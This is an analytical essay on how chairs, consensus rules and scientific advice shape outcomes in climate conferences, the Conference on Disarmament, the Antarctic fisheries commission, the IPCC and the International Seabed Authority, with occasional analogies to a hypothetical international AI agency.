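The conference of the parties to the UN climate convention, or COP, meets every year and has almost 200 members. It has no rule for voting on matters of substance. When members drafted their rules of procedure in the 1990s, they couldn't agree on what majority a decision should need, partly because oil exporters wanted to keep consensus, so they have applied the draft ever since without the article on voting. The presidency rotates among the UN's five regional groups, and a minister from the host country usually holds it for a year.

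Denmark held the presidency in 2009, when governments hoped to agree in Copenhagen on a successor to the Kyoto Protocol. Danish officials had written a draft and shown it to a few governments. *The Guardian* published it on the conference's second day. Many developing countries objected to the secrecy and to the draft's contents, which they thought shifted duties from rich countries to poor ones. For the rest of the conference, they suspected that the text in front of them was not the real one.

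They were partly right. On the last day, 18 December, the leaders of roughly thirty countries worked on a short political agreement, and Barack Obama settled the final points with the leaders of China, India, Brazil and South Africa. Obama announced the deal to the press before most delegations had seen it. Lars Løkke Rasmussen, the Danish prime minister, had taken over the chair on 16 December. He brought the text, the Copenhagen Accord, to the full conference at about three in the morning on 19 December and gave members an hour to consider it. Tuvalu, Venezuela, Bolivia, Cuba, Nicaragua and Sudan rejected it. After a night of argument, with Rasmussen no longer in the chair, the conference agreed only to "take note of" the accord, acknowledging it without adopting it.

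All the countries whose emissions mattered most had accepted the accord, as had most others. Unlike in the Uruguay Round, the big powers' agreement did not lead all the others to accept, because Bolivia and Tuvalu had very little to lose by refusing.

Patricia Espinosa, Mexico's foreign minister, chaired the next conference, in Cancún in December 2010. She had spent much of the year consulting governments and had promised that there would be no hidden Mexican text. There she asked pairs of ministers, each with one from a rich country and one from a developing country, to seek agreement on the disputed subjects. The presidency then assembled a compromise, drawing heavily on the official working groups' drafts, and released it to everyone on the afternoon of the last scheduled day. Delegates gave Espinosa a standing ovation that evening and had until after midnight to study the text.

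Only Bolivia rejected it. Its ambassador, Pablo Solón, argued that the emission pledges would allow four degrees of warming and that there was no consensus without Bolivia. Espinosa answered that consensus did not mean unanimity and that one country could not veto what all the others wanted. She promised to record the objection and brought down the gavel.

The Cancún Agreements contained much of what the conference had declined to adopt a year before, including the goal of limiting warming to two degrees, national emission pledges and $100 billion a year for developing countries by 2020. The large emitters' positions had barely changed, so a deal that nearly everyone could accept seems to have existed in Copenhagen, and Denmark's handling of the text was part of why governments did not reach it. *Why Do Only Some Chairs Act as Successful Mediators?* (Walker and Biedenkopf, 2020) argues that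 negotiators let a chair go beyond procedure and mediate when they trust the chair's competence and good faith, as they did with Espinosa but not with Rasmussen.

Other things had changed besides the chairing. Governments had had a year to get used to the accord, and few wanted a second public failure. Expectations were also much lower in Cancún, where nobody was waiting for a treaty.

Governments did most of the early drafting of the 2015 Paris Agreement themselves, in a working group that began in 2012. In October 2015 the group's two co-chairs, from Algeria and the United States, issued a much shorter text. Developing countries complained that it left out their proposals, and put them back in. On 5 December, halfway through the conference, the group handed a long draft full of brackets to Laurent Fabius, the French foreign minister and the conference's president. From then on the presidency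 did the drafting. It issued new versions on 9 and 10 December, heard reactions in overnight ministerial meetings, and released a final text without brackets in the early afternoon of 12 December. The conference adopted it that evening.

One word nearly stopped the Paris Agreement. The final text said that developed countries "shall" set economy-wide emission targets, where earlier drafts had used "should". The Obama administration feared that a binding duty would need the Senate's approval, which it couldn't get. The presidency had a secretariat official read out the change back to "should" in a list of technical corrections, instead of reopening the text. Fabius gavelled the agreement through soon afterwards. Nicaragua had wanted to speak before the decision but got the floor only after it.

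France managed the talks skilfully, but Fabius also had many acceptable deals to choose from. The United States and China had announced their targets together a year earlier. The agreement lets each government choose its own target, so a government could accept it without committing to much more than it already planned. That design widened the winset before the French presidency drafted the final text.

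### Declaring consensus over an objection

A chair who declares a decision adopted despite a formal objection, as Espinosa did in Cancún, in effect changes the rule from unanimity to unanimity minus one.

The change can give a drafter many more options. In the first section's example, adding a third government that was nearly content with the status quo cut the winset from 40 points to 10. A chair who could ignore that government's objection could again choose from the full 40-point range.

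Chairs at climate conferences have passed decisions over objections several times, with different consequences. After its objection was overruled at Cancún, Bolivia talked of going to the International Court of Justice, but no case followed. In Doha in 2012, Abdullah bin Hamad Al-Attiyah of Qatar gavelled through a set of decisions in quick succession while Russia was trying to object. Russia, Belarus and Ukraine opposed new limits on their use of surplus emission allowances. At the next preparatory talks, in Bonn in June 2013, the three refused to approve the agenda of one of the convention's two permanent subsidiary bodies, demanding a debate on how the conference makes decisions. That body did no substantive work during the two-week session.

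India had less success in Baku in 2024. Before India could speak, Mukhtar Babayev of Azerbaijan declared that a finance goal of $300 billion a year was adopted. India's delegate then rejected the goal and called the adoption stage-managed, but the decision stood. India could have retaliated as Russia did, but developing countries were due to receive the money, and reopening the goal might have left them with none.

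A chair's ruling holds only if the other members support it. They have supported rulings against one isolated country and against three, though the second led to a lost session the following year. Rasmussen faced half a dozen objectors and a resentful hall, and could not have made such a ruling hold. In an AI agency, a chair might succeed in overruling a small member, but the United States or China could leave or ignore the decision. The practice would then mostly prevent other members from blocking deals between those two.

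In 2011, Mexico and Papua New Guinea proposed that the climate talks decide by a three-quarters majority vote when all efforts at consensus have failed. Members have never adopted the proposal. In 2026 they again failed to agree on an agenda item about decision-making and carried it over to the next conference, according to *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026).

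### Belém and Antalya

At the 2025 conference in Belém, more than 80 countries asked for a "roadmap" for moving away from fossil fuels. The conference president, the Brazilian diplomat André Corrêa do Lago, included it as an option in an early draft. The version the presidency released on the last scheduled day, 21 November, mentioned neither the roadmap nor fossil fuels. About thirty governments had written to say they couldn't support a text without the roadmap, and the EU threatened to block the outcome. Saudi Arabia and other producers would not accept a text that included it.

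After a night of talks the EU gave way. The adopted text referred to the "UAE Consensus", the 2023 Dubai decisions that called for a transition away from fossil fuels, but did not mention fossil fuels itself. Corrêa do Lago promised to write a roadmap on the presidency's own authority, outside the formal decisions. Colombia then protested that he had gavelled through a related decision on cutting emissions while Colombia was asking to speak. He suspended the meeting, consulted, and ruled that the decision stood.

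Türkiye and Australia both wanted to host the 2026 conference, and neither would withdraw. Their regional group also chooses hosts by consensus, so they agreed in Belém that Türkiye would host and preside, and Australia would lead the negotiations. In Antalya in November 2026, Murat Kurum, Türkiye's environment minister, chaired the plenaries, while Chris Bowen, Australia's climate minister, was President of Negotiations.

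The two began the second week with an elaborate plan. Kung (2026), in *Cop 31 presidencies outline mode of work for final stretch of talks*, describes four tracks, including consultations by the presidency and by pairs of ministers. Kurum also invited all the ministers to a "Divan", a frank discussion in one room where he said they would not negotiate text.

The draft texts came late. Chatterjee and Kung report that since Thursday 19 November, delegations had seen no new drafts and the presidency had not consulted several developing-country groups. The final drafts appeared in the early hours of Sunday 22 November, more than a day after the conference should have ended, and the last plenary began that afternoon. Chatterjee and Kung write for Third World Network, an advocacy group that generally sides with developing countries, and much of their account comes from unnamed sources.

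The main text was a general political statement, the Antalya Pact. The Local's *Climate deal collapses in chaotic end to COP31* (2026) reports that the presidency had proposed a deal that didn't mention fossil fuels. Ireland's climate minister, Darragh O'Brien, refused to endorse it on behalf of the EU. Panama and the Marshall Islands also refused, as did the United Kingdom, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). Other governments had warned the presidency against putting the roadmap in the text. According to Chatterjee and Kung, groups totaling more than 100 countries, including the Arab and African states, did not support its inclusion, and some said they couldn't join a consensus that included voluntary initiatives.

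Kurum did not try to declare consensus. He told the plenary that parties objected and that the decisions "have not been adopted", according to Xinhua's *COP31 fails to reach consensus on Antalya Pact* (2026). Afterwards he ruled out writing another draft. The presidency said members agreed on 36 other agenda items, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*, though Carbon Brief describes some of the main results as fairly limited or procedural.

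The draft had also included a proposal from the host, Türkiye, to raise electricity's share of the world's final energy use to 35 percent by 2035 (Hürriyet Daily News' *Kurum rules out new draft after COP31 deadlock*). Tallberg's theory predicts this kind of addition. The pact failed, but about 80 countries signed up to the target outside the negotiations, which reduced Türkiye's loss.

#### Could another chair have saved the pact?

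Bowen blamed "unbridgeable red lines". Taken at face value, the public positions left no text that every party would accept, because some insisted on naming fossil fuels and others on leaving them out. But negotiators exaggerate their limits, and the EU had made a similar threat in Belém before accepting a text that only alluded to the Dubai decisions. Kurum said the Antalya draft also kept a reference to Dubai, and he and Bowen may have expected the EU to settle for a reference like that again.

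The EU may have raised its demands since Belém, or it may have wanted to restore the credibility of its threats. Either way, it had little to lose by refusing. The Dubai decisions stay in force without the pact, and from the EU's point of view they already contained a better sentence on fossil fuels than the draft did. The pact also included a promise to at least triple finance for adapting to climate change, but this mattered more to the countries that would receive the money than to the EU.

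The late drafts and patchy consultation probably did some harm, as they had in Copenhagen, and the split presidency may have added to the confusion. Developing-country negotiators complained first to the Australians and then, through a larger group, to the Turkish side, and one of them apparently suggested that Türkiye take over the negotiations. Still, it's hard to think of wording from a single, better organised chair that everyone would have accepted, because the main powers disagreed about the content. In Copenhagen, the main powers already supported the rejected text, and Espinosa could get most of it adopted a year later.

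When a chair cannot get consensus, it can publish a text in its own name, as Brazil did with the roadmap. One negotiator from a developing country suggested a presidency declaration to Bowen's team in Antalya. Such a text binds nobody but can have some effect. More than 100 countries eventually associated themselves with the Copenhagen Accord, which gave Espinosa much of her material.

### Four weeks at a time in Geneva

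Climate presidents have a year to learn what governments will accept, but presidents of the Conference on Disarmament, the UN's negotiating forum for arms control treaties, have four weeks. The Conference has 65 members, including all nine states with nuclear weapons, and decides by consensus. Under its rules of procedure (Conference on Disarmament (2022)), the presidency rotates among members in English alphabetical order, following a sequence that began in January 1979.

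The Conference sits for 24 weeks a year, in parts of ten, seven and seven weeks. Each president serves for four of those weeks, so there are six presidents a year, and each member gets a turn about once every eleven years. Because the parts don't divide evenly by four, a recess of several weeks interrupts the terms of the third and fifth presidents each year.

The last treaty text to come out of the Conference was the nuclear test ban of 1996. India blocked consensus on it that August. Australia then took the text to the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough, and the Assembly adopted it by 158 votes to 3. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that monitors the talks, reports in *Adoption of the 2013 annual report* (2013) that Myanmar's foreign minister regretted a 17th consecutive year of stalemate in 2013. By that count, 2026 was the 30th.

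The Conference on Disarmament must adopt a programme of work by consensus each year, and this takes up much of its time. In 2024 it took from January until 13 June, when the year's fourth president, Iraq's ambassador, won agreement to set up five discussion groups. In that decision, which the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints, the Conference acknowledged a "longstanding impasse" on beginning negotiations on any subject.

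In 2025 the first president, from Italy, got members to re-establish the same groups by 30 January. The groups mostly discussed what they might do later. The one on nuclear disarmament "extensively discussed areas of possible convergence" on its possible future work, according to the annual report (Conference on Disarmament (2025)). Members also disagreed over which non-member states could take part in 2025, and admitted 16 of the 32 that asked. Greece's request for full membership has been pending since 1982.

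The Conference on Disarmament began 2026 with the same eight agenda items as the year before. Pakistan became the year's last president in August, and its representative, Tahir Hussain Andrabi, said his main responsibility was to get the annual report adopted (APP, *International security environment deteriorated markedly*, 2026).

#### The treaty that nobody can start negotiating

The longest dispute is over a ban on producing fissile material, the highly enriched uranium and plutonium used in nuclear weapons. The United States, India and several other nuclear powers have wanted a treaty that stops new production and leaves existing stocks alone. Pakistan says this would lock in India's larger stock, and wants the negotiations to cover existing material too. Pakistan would veto a treaty that ignores stocks and the others would veto one that cuts theirs, so no wording on this issue alone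 can pass.

Members also block negotiations on other subjects. China and Russia want a treaty against weapons in space, which the United States has long opposed. Many states without nuclear weapons want negotiations on nuclear disarmament, which most of the nuclear powers refuse.

For years, presidents of the Conference on Disarmament have sought a deal by proposing programmes of work that combine fissile material, space weapons, disarmament and security guarantees for non-nuclear states. But Pakistan regards its balance with India as a question of survival, so perhaps nothing offered on the other items could persuade it to make a concession on fissile material.

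### Short terms or an empty winset?

Critics of the four-week presidency have a reasonable case. In that time a president has to meet 64 other delegations, learn their limits, write a text and test it, and then pass the file to someone who may not share the same priorities. Espinosa needed most of a year to win the trust that made the Cancún agreement possible. The 2024 session also looks like the discontinuity that Tallberg expects from rotation, because only the fourth president managed to settle the programme of work.

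Andrabi disagrees. He told the Conference in August 2026 that the bus is not at fault when its passengers can't agree on a destination, and that the same body had negotiated landmark treaties under essentially the same rules. He represents Pakistan, which has blocked the fissile material talks for years, so he has an obvious reason to defend those rules. But the history supports him. The four-week rotation dates from 1979, and under it the Conference finished the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1992 and most of the work on the test ban in 1996.

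The Conference set up a committee for each of those treaties, with a chair who served for a year. These chairs, rotating presidents aside, wrote the compromise texts: Adolf von Wagner of Germany drafted the one on chemical weapons, and Jaap Ramaker of the Netherlands drafted the one on nuclear tests. Members who want a treaty can therefore get a longer-serving drafter without changing the presidency, but they have to agree by consensus to create the committee, which they no longer do.

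Presidents have also worked together across terms. Five ambassadors who had each held the presidency proposed a joint programme of work in 2002. Since 2006, the six presidents of each year have coordinated their plans. Neither effort led to treaty negotiations.

In May 2009, Algeria's ambassador, Idriss Jazaïry, got consensus on a programme that included negotiations on fissile material. Algeria was the third president that year, so its term spanned the spring recess, which may have left more time for private talks. Pakistan joined the consensus but then, over the summer, refused to agree to the practical arrangements for starting work. A president with a very short term had found a text that all the members would adopt, but the programme failed because Pakistan did not want the negotiations it called for.

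Related talks have also struggled under chairs who serve longer terms. A single president runs each review conference of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, usually after months of preparation. The 2026 conference ended without consensus (UN News' *Review of landmark nuclear treaty breaks up without consensus* (2026)), as did those of 2015 and 2022. The experts preparing talks on autonomous weapons worked under the same Dutch chair in both 2024 and 2025. Those talks reached an agreement in November 2026, but opposition from the United States, Russia and other arms producers had weakened it, and it left open whether any future measures would be binding (CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026)).

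No body has changed only the length of its chair's term, so we can't measure exactly how much that length matters. The climate presidency lasted a year in Copenhagen, Cancún, Paris and Antalya, yet the results ranged from collapse to a treaty. At the Conference on Disarmament, the term stayed at four weeks while the results went from two major treaties to none. Short terms seem to explain some of the delay over procedure, and they could keep members from finding a deal that they would all want. But most of the Conference's 30 years of stalemate comes from the lack of such a deal.

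The chair's short term may be partly a result of the disagreement, because governments that dislike every likely outcome have little reason to want a stronger chair. When members discussed reviving the Conference in 2013, Pakistan, Russia, Iran, India, Algeria and the United States all raised concerns about reinterpreting the consensus rule (Reaching Critical Will's *CD discusses revitalisation efforts*). The American delegate said only that some minor procedural matters might not need consensus.

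Taking a text elsewhere, as Australia did with the test ban, gets around a veto on adoption but doesn't bind the government that cast it. The test ban treaty can't take effect until 44 named states ratify it, and it is still not in force. Of those states, India has never signed, and the United States and China have signed but not ratified.

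## A scientific committee under consensus: Antarctic fisheries and marine reserves

A rotating chair usually knows less about the subject than the delegations do. A committee of scientists would not have that weakness, and governments might find its drafts harder to dismiss as one country's wishes. The Commission for the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources (CCAMLR), which regulates fishing around Antarctica, has had such a committee since the early 1980s. The Commission's members are the EU and 26 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, and any member can block a decision.

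### Who advises, who drafts and who decides

The founding treaty, CCAMLR's *The Convention for the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources (CAMLR Convention)*, requires the Commission to base its measures on "the best scientific evidence available" and to take "full account" of its Scientific Committee's advice. The Committee assesses stocks, studies how fishing affects the animals that feed on them, and can send the Commission recommendations without being asked. But the Commission doesn't have to accept the advice, and because it decides matters of substance by consensus, one government can block advice that every scientist supports. Advice that governments can't agree on has no effect, whereas in some technical bodies advice stands unless members reject it.

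The Committee is not independent of those governments either, because each member of the Commission appoints one representative with "suitable scientific qualifications". Under its rules of procedure (CCAMLR, 2023), the Committee normally agrees its advice by consensus too. If it can't, its report must set out all the views, and dissenters may also write to the Commission directly. One government's scientist can therefore prevent a recommendation, but the Commission still learns what the others think.

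The Committee comes closest to drafting a decision when it recommends a catch limit, because the Commission usually adopts the number unchanged. Governments draft everything else, including proposals for marine reserves. Any member can put an item on the agenda and submit a proposal, and any member can object to any proposal. A proposal that fails generally has to wait until the next annual meeting. The chair rotates among the members in alphabetical order, normally every two years, and has no special right to draft proposals.

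Two other rules affect how much a veto matters. Members must also agree by consensus on whether a matter is one of substance, so nobody can avoid a veto by reclassifying the question, the way the EU did with Russia's frozen money. And a government that joins a consensus can still opt out of the measure within 90 days of being notified, so its agreement in the meeting is not a final commitment.

### How the Ross Sea reserve got through

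The United States and New Zealand each drafted a plan for a reserve in the Ross Sea, south of New Zealand, and in 2012 merged them into a joint plan covering about 2.3 million square kilometres. At a special meeting in Germany in July 2013, Russia questioned whether the Commission had the legal power to create such reserves, although it had created a small one near the South Orkney Islands in 2009.

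The two governments then made several changes:

- Later in 2013 they cut the area by about 40 percent. They dropped a zone meant to protect toothfish spawning grounds, because the Scientific Committee had found the evidence for it weak.
- In 2015 they added a zone in which ships could catch krill for research, and China dropped its opposition.
- They kept another zone open to some toothfish fishing, and left the total toothfish catch for the region as it was.
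- They agreed that the reserve would expire after 35 years.

Russia accepted this version, and the Commission adopted it on 28 October 2016. The reserve covers 1.55 million square kilometres, and commercial fishing is banned in about 1.12 million of them. EU Reporter wrote that Karmenu Vella, the EU's fisheries commissioner, hoped the decision would help lead to reserves in the Weddell Sea and East Antarctica.

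Of these changes, only the removal of the spawning zone clearly came from scientific advice. The rest reduced the reserve's burden on countries that fish. Other pressures also helped secure agreement. John Kerry, the American secretary of state, had lobbied Moscow directly, and Russia held the Commission's rotating chair in 2016, which would have made another failure more awkward for it.

The expiry date was probably the most valuable concession the reserve's supporters made to get it adopted. A permanent reserve would need consensus to repeal, so any government that accepted one would be giving up its influence over that part of the ocean for good. With an expiry date, the members will need consensus to keep the reserve after 2052, so any opponent can veto its renewal.

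### Ten years without another reserve

Vella's hope has not been fulfilled so far. Four more proposals are pending: one for East Antarctica, two for parts of the Weddell Sea, and one from Argentina and Chile for the waters around the Antarctic Peninsula. The Peninsula reserve would cover 460,000 square kilometres, an area larger than Germany, according to South Africa Today.

CCAMLR's *Report of the Forty-fourth Meeting of the Commission* (2025) records the arguments. Nineteen members now sponsor the East Antarctic plan, which its drafters have been revising for 12 years. Most members consider all four proposals ready for adoption. Russia and China object that the proposals lack sufficient baseline data, measurable goals and a full research and monitoring plan. Russia also wants the East Antarctic plan split into three proposals, and China says that plan has changed little since 2018.

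China and Russia both want new general rules first. China wants the rules to define what a reserve is and to require a complete monitoring plan in advance and an expiry date. Under its timetable, members would discuss the rules in 2026 and consider a revised draft in 2027. Sponsors would rewrite their proposals to fit the rules and submit them for review only after that. Russia would suspend all discussion of new reserves until the rules were in force, and would also apply the rules to the two existing reserves.

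Some of this is reasonable. The Commission reviews fishing rules far more often than reserves, and a huge reserve is expensive to monitor. Governments have good reason to ask for an expiry date on a decision they can't later repeal.

The demand for monitoring plans is harder to take at face value. The existing rules require only the main elements of a plan before the Commission adopts a reserve. The Scientific Committee has endorsed a full plan for the Ross Sea, but the Commission has never adopted it. Russia says that without an approved plan nobody can judge whether a reserve is working. But approval requires consensus, so the governments that complain about the missing plan can also block its approval.

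Most members reply that the treaty asks for the best evidence available, and that an opponent can raise the standard for "sufficient" evidence indefinitely. They also complain that objectors demand much more proof for closing an area than for opening one to fishing.

The Ross Sea negotiations support the view that a lack of evidence is not the main obstacle. China and Russia agreed to the reserve after the sponsors changed the terms on krill, toothfish and duration. If the same is true now, another decade of data will help the East Antarctic plan less than a better offer would. But the sponsors have less to offer than they did in 2016, because they have already made many of these concessions.

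### Toothfish around South Georgia

For a long time, scientific advice carried more weight in setting catch limits than in any other part of the Commission's work. In October 2021 Russia blocked the limit for Patagonian toothfish around South Georgia, a British-administered island in the South Atlantic that Argentina claims. The other members supported a limit of about 2,000 tonnes, based on the usual stock assessment. Russia argued that the fleet was catching too many young fish and that the fishery should close.

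Fishing continued under licences that Britain issued on its own authority from 2022, and the members still had no agreed limit in 2025. Russia now wants two British ships, the *Argos Helena* and the *Nordic Prince*, added to the Commission's list of illegal fishing vessels. Argentina also calls the fishing illegal. Britain says the ships operate under lawful domestic rules and in line with the treaty.

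If Russia's aim was to protect young toothfish, the veto failed, because it removed the shared limit and left the decision to the government with ships and a claim to the waters. A veto preserves the status quo only if no member can change it alone. An AI agency whose agreed limits expired every year would have the same problem. If one government refused to renew them, companies in every country would be subject only to national rules.

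In 2025 the Commission did agree on a catch limit for another fish in the same waters, mackerel icefish. It set the limit at 3,430 tonnes for the coming season, and Russia did not object. But the limit mattered little in practice, because vessels had caught only nine tonnes of icefish there by the end of July, according to CCAMLR's scientists.

### The krill limits that expired

Krill are small crustaceans that whales, penguins and seals eat, and fleets catch them for fish feed and dietary supplements. Since 1991 the members have limited the catch on the South Atlantic side of the Antarctic to 620,000 tonnes a year. A second measure divided that total among four areas so that ships wouldn't concentrate where predators feed. It allowed 155,000 tonnes around the Antarctic Peninsula.

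The second measure had an expiry date, and in 2024 the members failed to renew it. The American and Australian delegations later blamed one member's refusal, without naming the member. China says that nobody asked for the measure to end, that it expired under its own terms, and that other governments wasted the chance of a better one by insisting on a package that included the Peninsula reserve.

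With the area limits gone, ships took 359,226 tonnes of krill near the Peninsula in the 2024–25 season, more than double the previous season's catch. The fishery reached its overall limit for the first time and closed on 1 August 2025. Walters (2026), in *The krill crisis*, reports that the fishery reached the limit again on 12 August 2026, more than three months before the season was due to end.

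The Scientific Committee met shortly before the Commission in October 2025. Its members, who include Chinese and Russian scientists, agreed that the overall limit alone was "not precautionary" because the catch was so concentrated. They also agreed that the Commission urgently needed to spread the catch out, but they couldn't agree on the numbers.

| Krill near the Antarctic Peninsula | Tonnes a year |
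|---|---|
| Area limit that expired in 2024 | 155,000 |
| Updated area limit that the Committee discussed in 2025 | 248,000 |
| Actual catch, 2024–25 | 359,226 |
| British option, reached in stages over three years | 395,000 |
| Norwegian proposal | 668,101 |

Norway's plan would have raised the combined limit for all four areas to nearly 1.2 million tonnes, as Mongabay's *Antarctic conservation summit closes with stalemate on MPAs, krill fishing rules* (2025) reports. It would also have closed some zones and spread the catch more widely. During the meeting, Norway rewrote its draft to meet objections, and the United States offered a resolution that only recorded the points members seemed to agree on. Neither text got consensus. Many governments would have accepted the old area limits for another year, but China called that an "outdated path".

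China also told the Commission that crowding is natural in fishing and had done no ecological harm, and that the current rules were fully precautionary. Its scientists had joined a consensus to the contrary only days earlier. The duty to take "full account" didn't stop a government from rejecting a finding that its own representative had not blocked.

China is right that the governments that favour conservation also decline to act on scientific advice until they get something in return. Norway's figure of 668,101 tonnes comes from an estimate that the Scientific Committee treated in 2022 as based on the best available science. Australia, Chile, the EU and others refuse to raise the limit unless the Commission also adopts closed areas or better monitoring. They have a good argument, since a catch that is safe when spread out may not be safe if ships concentrate in a few places.

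#### A bad status quo with no agreed replacement

The American delegation said at the end of the 2025 meeting that nobody liked the status quo. One group mainly wants a higher krill catch and the other mainly wants protected areas, so every member might prefer a proposal covering both issues to the status quo. Chile offered to accept a higher catch if the Commission adopted the Peninsula reserve.

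China and Russia insist on treating the two issues separately. They may value the fishing grounds inside the reserve more than the extra krill outside it. Or they may be waiting for a better offer. Waiting became easier when the area limits expired, because ships can now take most of the total from the richest waters. But the early closures make waiting less attractive, because fleets that have to stop in August have a growing interest in a higher limit, and they can't get one without the consent of the governments that want the reserve.

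So far this hasn't been enough. The 2026 meeting ended on 30 October with no new reserves or krill rules, according to *Antarctic protection talks fail for 10th year amid krill fishing dispute* (Heilprin, 2026). *CCAMLR fails to establish a new marine protected area in Antarctica* (Heath, 2026) reports that Argentina and Chile, with support from Brazil and Uruguay, made some progress in talks on the Peninsula reserve. *The Tide Is Turning* (Eco News, 2026) presents the meeting as building momentum for a deal in 2027, though the Americans had said much the same about 2026 a year earlier.

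### How shared facts can widen the winset

Governments' positions depend on both what they want and what they believe will happen, and scientific advice can change those beliefs. In the AI example from the first section, no proposal could pass when the status quo was 35, the United States wanted 30 and China wanted 50. Suppose a joint scientific study convinced the United States that current systems were more dangerous than it had thought, and its ideal point rose to 45. Both governments would then accept anything between 35 and 55, so the scientists would have created a winset without proposing any limits themselves.

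The Antarctic record has some examples of this. The Committee's doubts about the spawning zone led the sponsors of the Ross Sea reserve to drop a part they couldn't defend. Every year the Commission adopts catch limits directly from the Committee's advice, some as low as 33 tonnes of toothfish in one small area. Without a common method for assessing the stocks, governments would have to bargain over each limit. *Fit for Purpose* (2022), a study of the treaty's law and politics, notes that several earlier reviews found the Commission had generally met its objective.

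Most of these successes came where governments already agreed on the goal. They all wanted a fishery that would last, and needed to know how much they could safely catch. For a reserve, they must instead decide how much fishing to give up for penguins, seabed life or future research. Better data can show what a closure would protect, but can't determine how much a fishing nation should value that protection.

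### When the dispute moves into the committee

The treaty gives weight to science, which also gives governments a reason to fight over the science. A government that simply rejects a measure looks obstructive, but if its scientist has found the evidence inadequate, it can say that it is following the treaty. Because the Committee works by consensus, a single scientist can deny the Commission a clear recommendation.

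A long argument over fishing gear in East Antarctica shows how this can work. Australia, France, Japan, South Korea and Spain want to study Antarctic toothfish there, using ships that fish with different kinds of longline. The Russian scientist S. Kasatkina says all the ships must use the same gear, or the results won't be comparable. She points out that ships recaptured only 57 of the 11,235 fish tagged and released between 2005 and 2018, and suggests that mixed gear may be the reason. All the other members' scientists reply that the recapture rate isn't unusually low and that well-known methods can correct for differences in gear.

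The Russian objection isn't absurd on technical grounds, so the sponsors redesigned the study to measure the effect of the gear itself. Russia still said no. By 2025 the argument had narrowed to the slash in the rules' requirement for "calibration/standardisation of sampling gear". Russia took this to require both, while the others thought either would do. The Committee asked the Commission what the phrase meant. The secretariat confirmed that the slash meant "or", but Russia kept its objection. The area, closed to this fishing since the 2018–19 season, stayed closed.

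It's difficult to prove that a scientific objection is insincere, especially as Russia has demanded more data both for fishing and for reserves. One test is whether a government's objection shrinks when the other side makes the changes it requested. The objection over gear did not, and those over the East Antarctic reserve have lasted through 12 years of revisions. On the Ross Sea, Russia agreed to a deal once the terms suited it, despite its doubts about the Commission's legal powers. These cases suggest that governments often used science to support positions they had already taken, though they don't show that this was true of every objection.

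Such disputes also damage the advice. If members expect one scientist to block a finding, the Committee may settle for vaguer wording or leave out the contested number, as it did with the krill limits. Individual scientists can also come under pressure. Ukraine told the 2025 meeting that Russia had imprisoned Leonid Pshenichnov, a biologist who had worked in Ukraine's CCAMLR delegation for decades, on charges related to his scientific work there. Several governments called for his release.

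The members can't easily fix the system, because reviewing it also takes consensus. In 2025 one member blocked a third outside review of the Commission's performance, though the EU had offered to fund it.

### The IPCC's line-by-line approval

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) separates the scientists from the governments more firmly. Volunteer researchers write its assessment reports and the first draft of a short summary for policymakers. Government delegates must then approve the summary line by line, by consensus. The authors attend and can refuse any wording that contradicts the underlying report.

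Governments can therefore weaken or delete a true statement, but they can't insert a false one. In Madrid in 1995, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait tried to soften the finding that people were changing the climate. Delegates argued for hours over one adjective before settling on "a discernible human influence". In Berlin in 2014, governments removed figures that grouped countries' emissions by income from a summary, because they feared what the groupings might imply for future treaty duties. The figures remained in the full public report.

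The drafters have two advantages that the Antarctic scientists lack. Their text exists before the governments start to bargain, and the underlying chapters remain even if a government vetoes the summary. When a CCAMLR scientist blocks a recommendation, the Commission receives a list of competing views instead.

But the IPCC has an easier job. It describes the climate and the likely effects of different policies, and its rules prevent it from recommending one. Governments that approve its text don't have to close coal mines as a result. If the same meeting also set emission limits, delegates would have much more reason to fight the authors over every line, and perhaps over who became an author. The UN's new scientific panel on AI will be easier to protect from such fights as long as its findings don't automatically trigger limits.

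## Recommendations that stand unless members reject them: seabed mining and trade disputes

Some treaties reverse the Antarctic commission's rule for scientific advice by using negative approval, under which a recommendation stands unless a stated number of members reject it. A government that dislikes the text must persuade enough others to reject it too. How much this helps the drafter depends mainly on how many others are needed.

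### Mining plans at the International Seabed Authority

The International Seabed Authority (ISA) regulates mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters. A company or state agency that wants to explore or mine there writes a plan of work, and a member country sponsors it. The Legal and Technical Commission, a body of 41 experts, reviews the plan and advises the Council of 36 governments.

The *Agreement relating to the implementation of part XI* (Official Journal of the European Communities, 1994), a treaty, sets the voting rule in paragraph 11 of section 3 of its annex. The Council "shall approve" a plan that the Commission recommends unless two thirds of the members present and voting, including a majority in each of the Council's chambers (voting groups), reject it. If the Council takes no decision within 60 days, or a longer period that it sets, the recommendation "shall be deemed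 to have been approved".

Three of the chambers have only four members each: big consumers or importers of the minerals, the biggest investors in seabed mining, and big exporters. Developing countries from the rest of the Council form the fourth chamber. If all 36 governments vote, a rejection needs 24 votes, including three of the four in each small chamber. Two governments in the investors' chamber can therefore save a plan that the other 34 want to reject. Pew Charitable Trusts (2023), an American charity that campaigns for ocean protection, says two abstentions would also save the plan. That seems wrong, because the treaty counts only members "present and voting", and UN bodies normally don't count members who abstain as voting.

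Without a favourable recommendation, the Council uses its ordinary rule for questions of substance:

| | Commission recommends approval | Commission recommends rejection, or nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Votes needed if all 36 vote | 24 to reject | 24 to approve |
| Votes with which a four-member chamber can prevent this | 2 | 3 |
| Result if the Council does nothing | plan approved | plan not approved |

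The Commission determines which side has to assemble the large majority. It decides by simple majority, so 21 experts can put this burden on the governments. But the applicant writes the plan, so the Commission and the applicant share agenda-setting power.

The 1994 treaty was meant to win over rich countries that had objected to the original seabed rules of 1982. According to a record of the talks from 1992, quoted by Pew, the procedure should ensure that "access would not be denied to applicants" whom the Commission had found qualified. Without that procedure, a company might spend years exploring and then lose a political vote.

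So far the Council has approved plans only for exploration. In July 2011, for instance, it followed the Commission's recommendation and approved a Chinese association's plan to explore for metal-rich sulphides, 14 months after the association had applied (International Seabed Authority's *Decision of the Council relating to an application for approval* (2011)).

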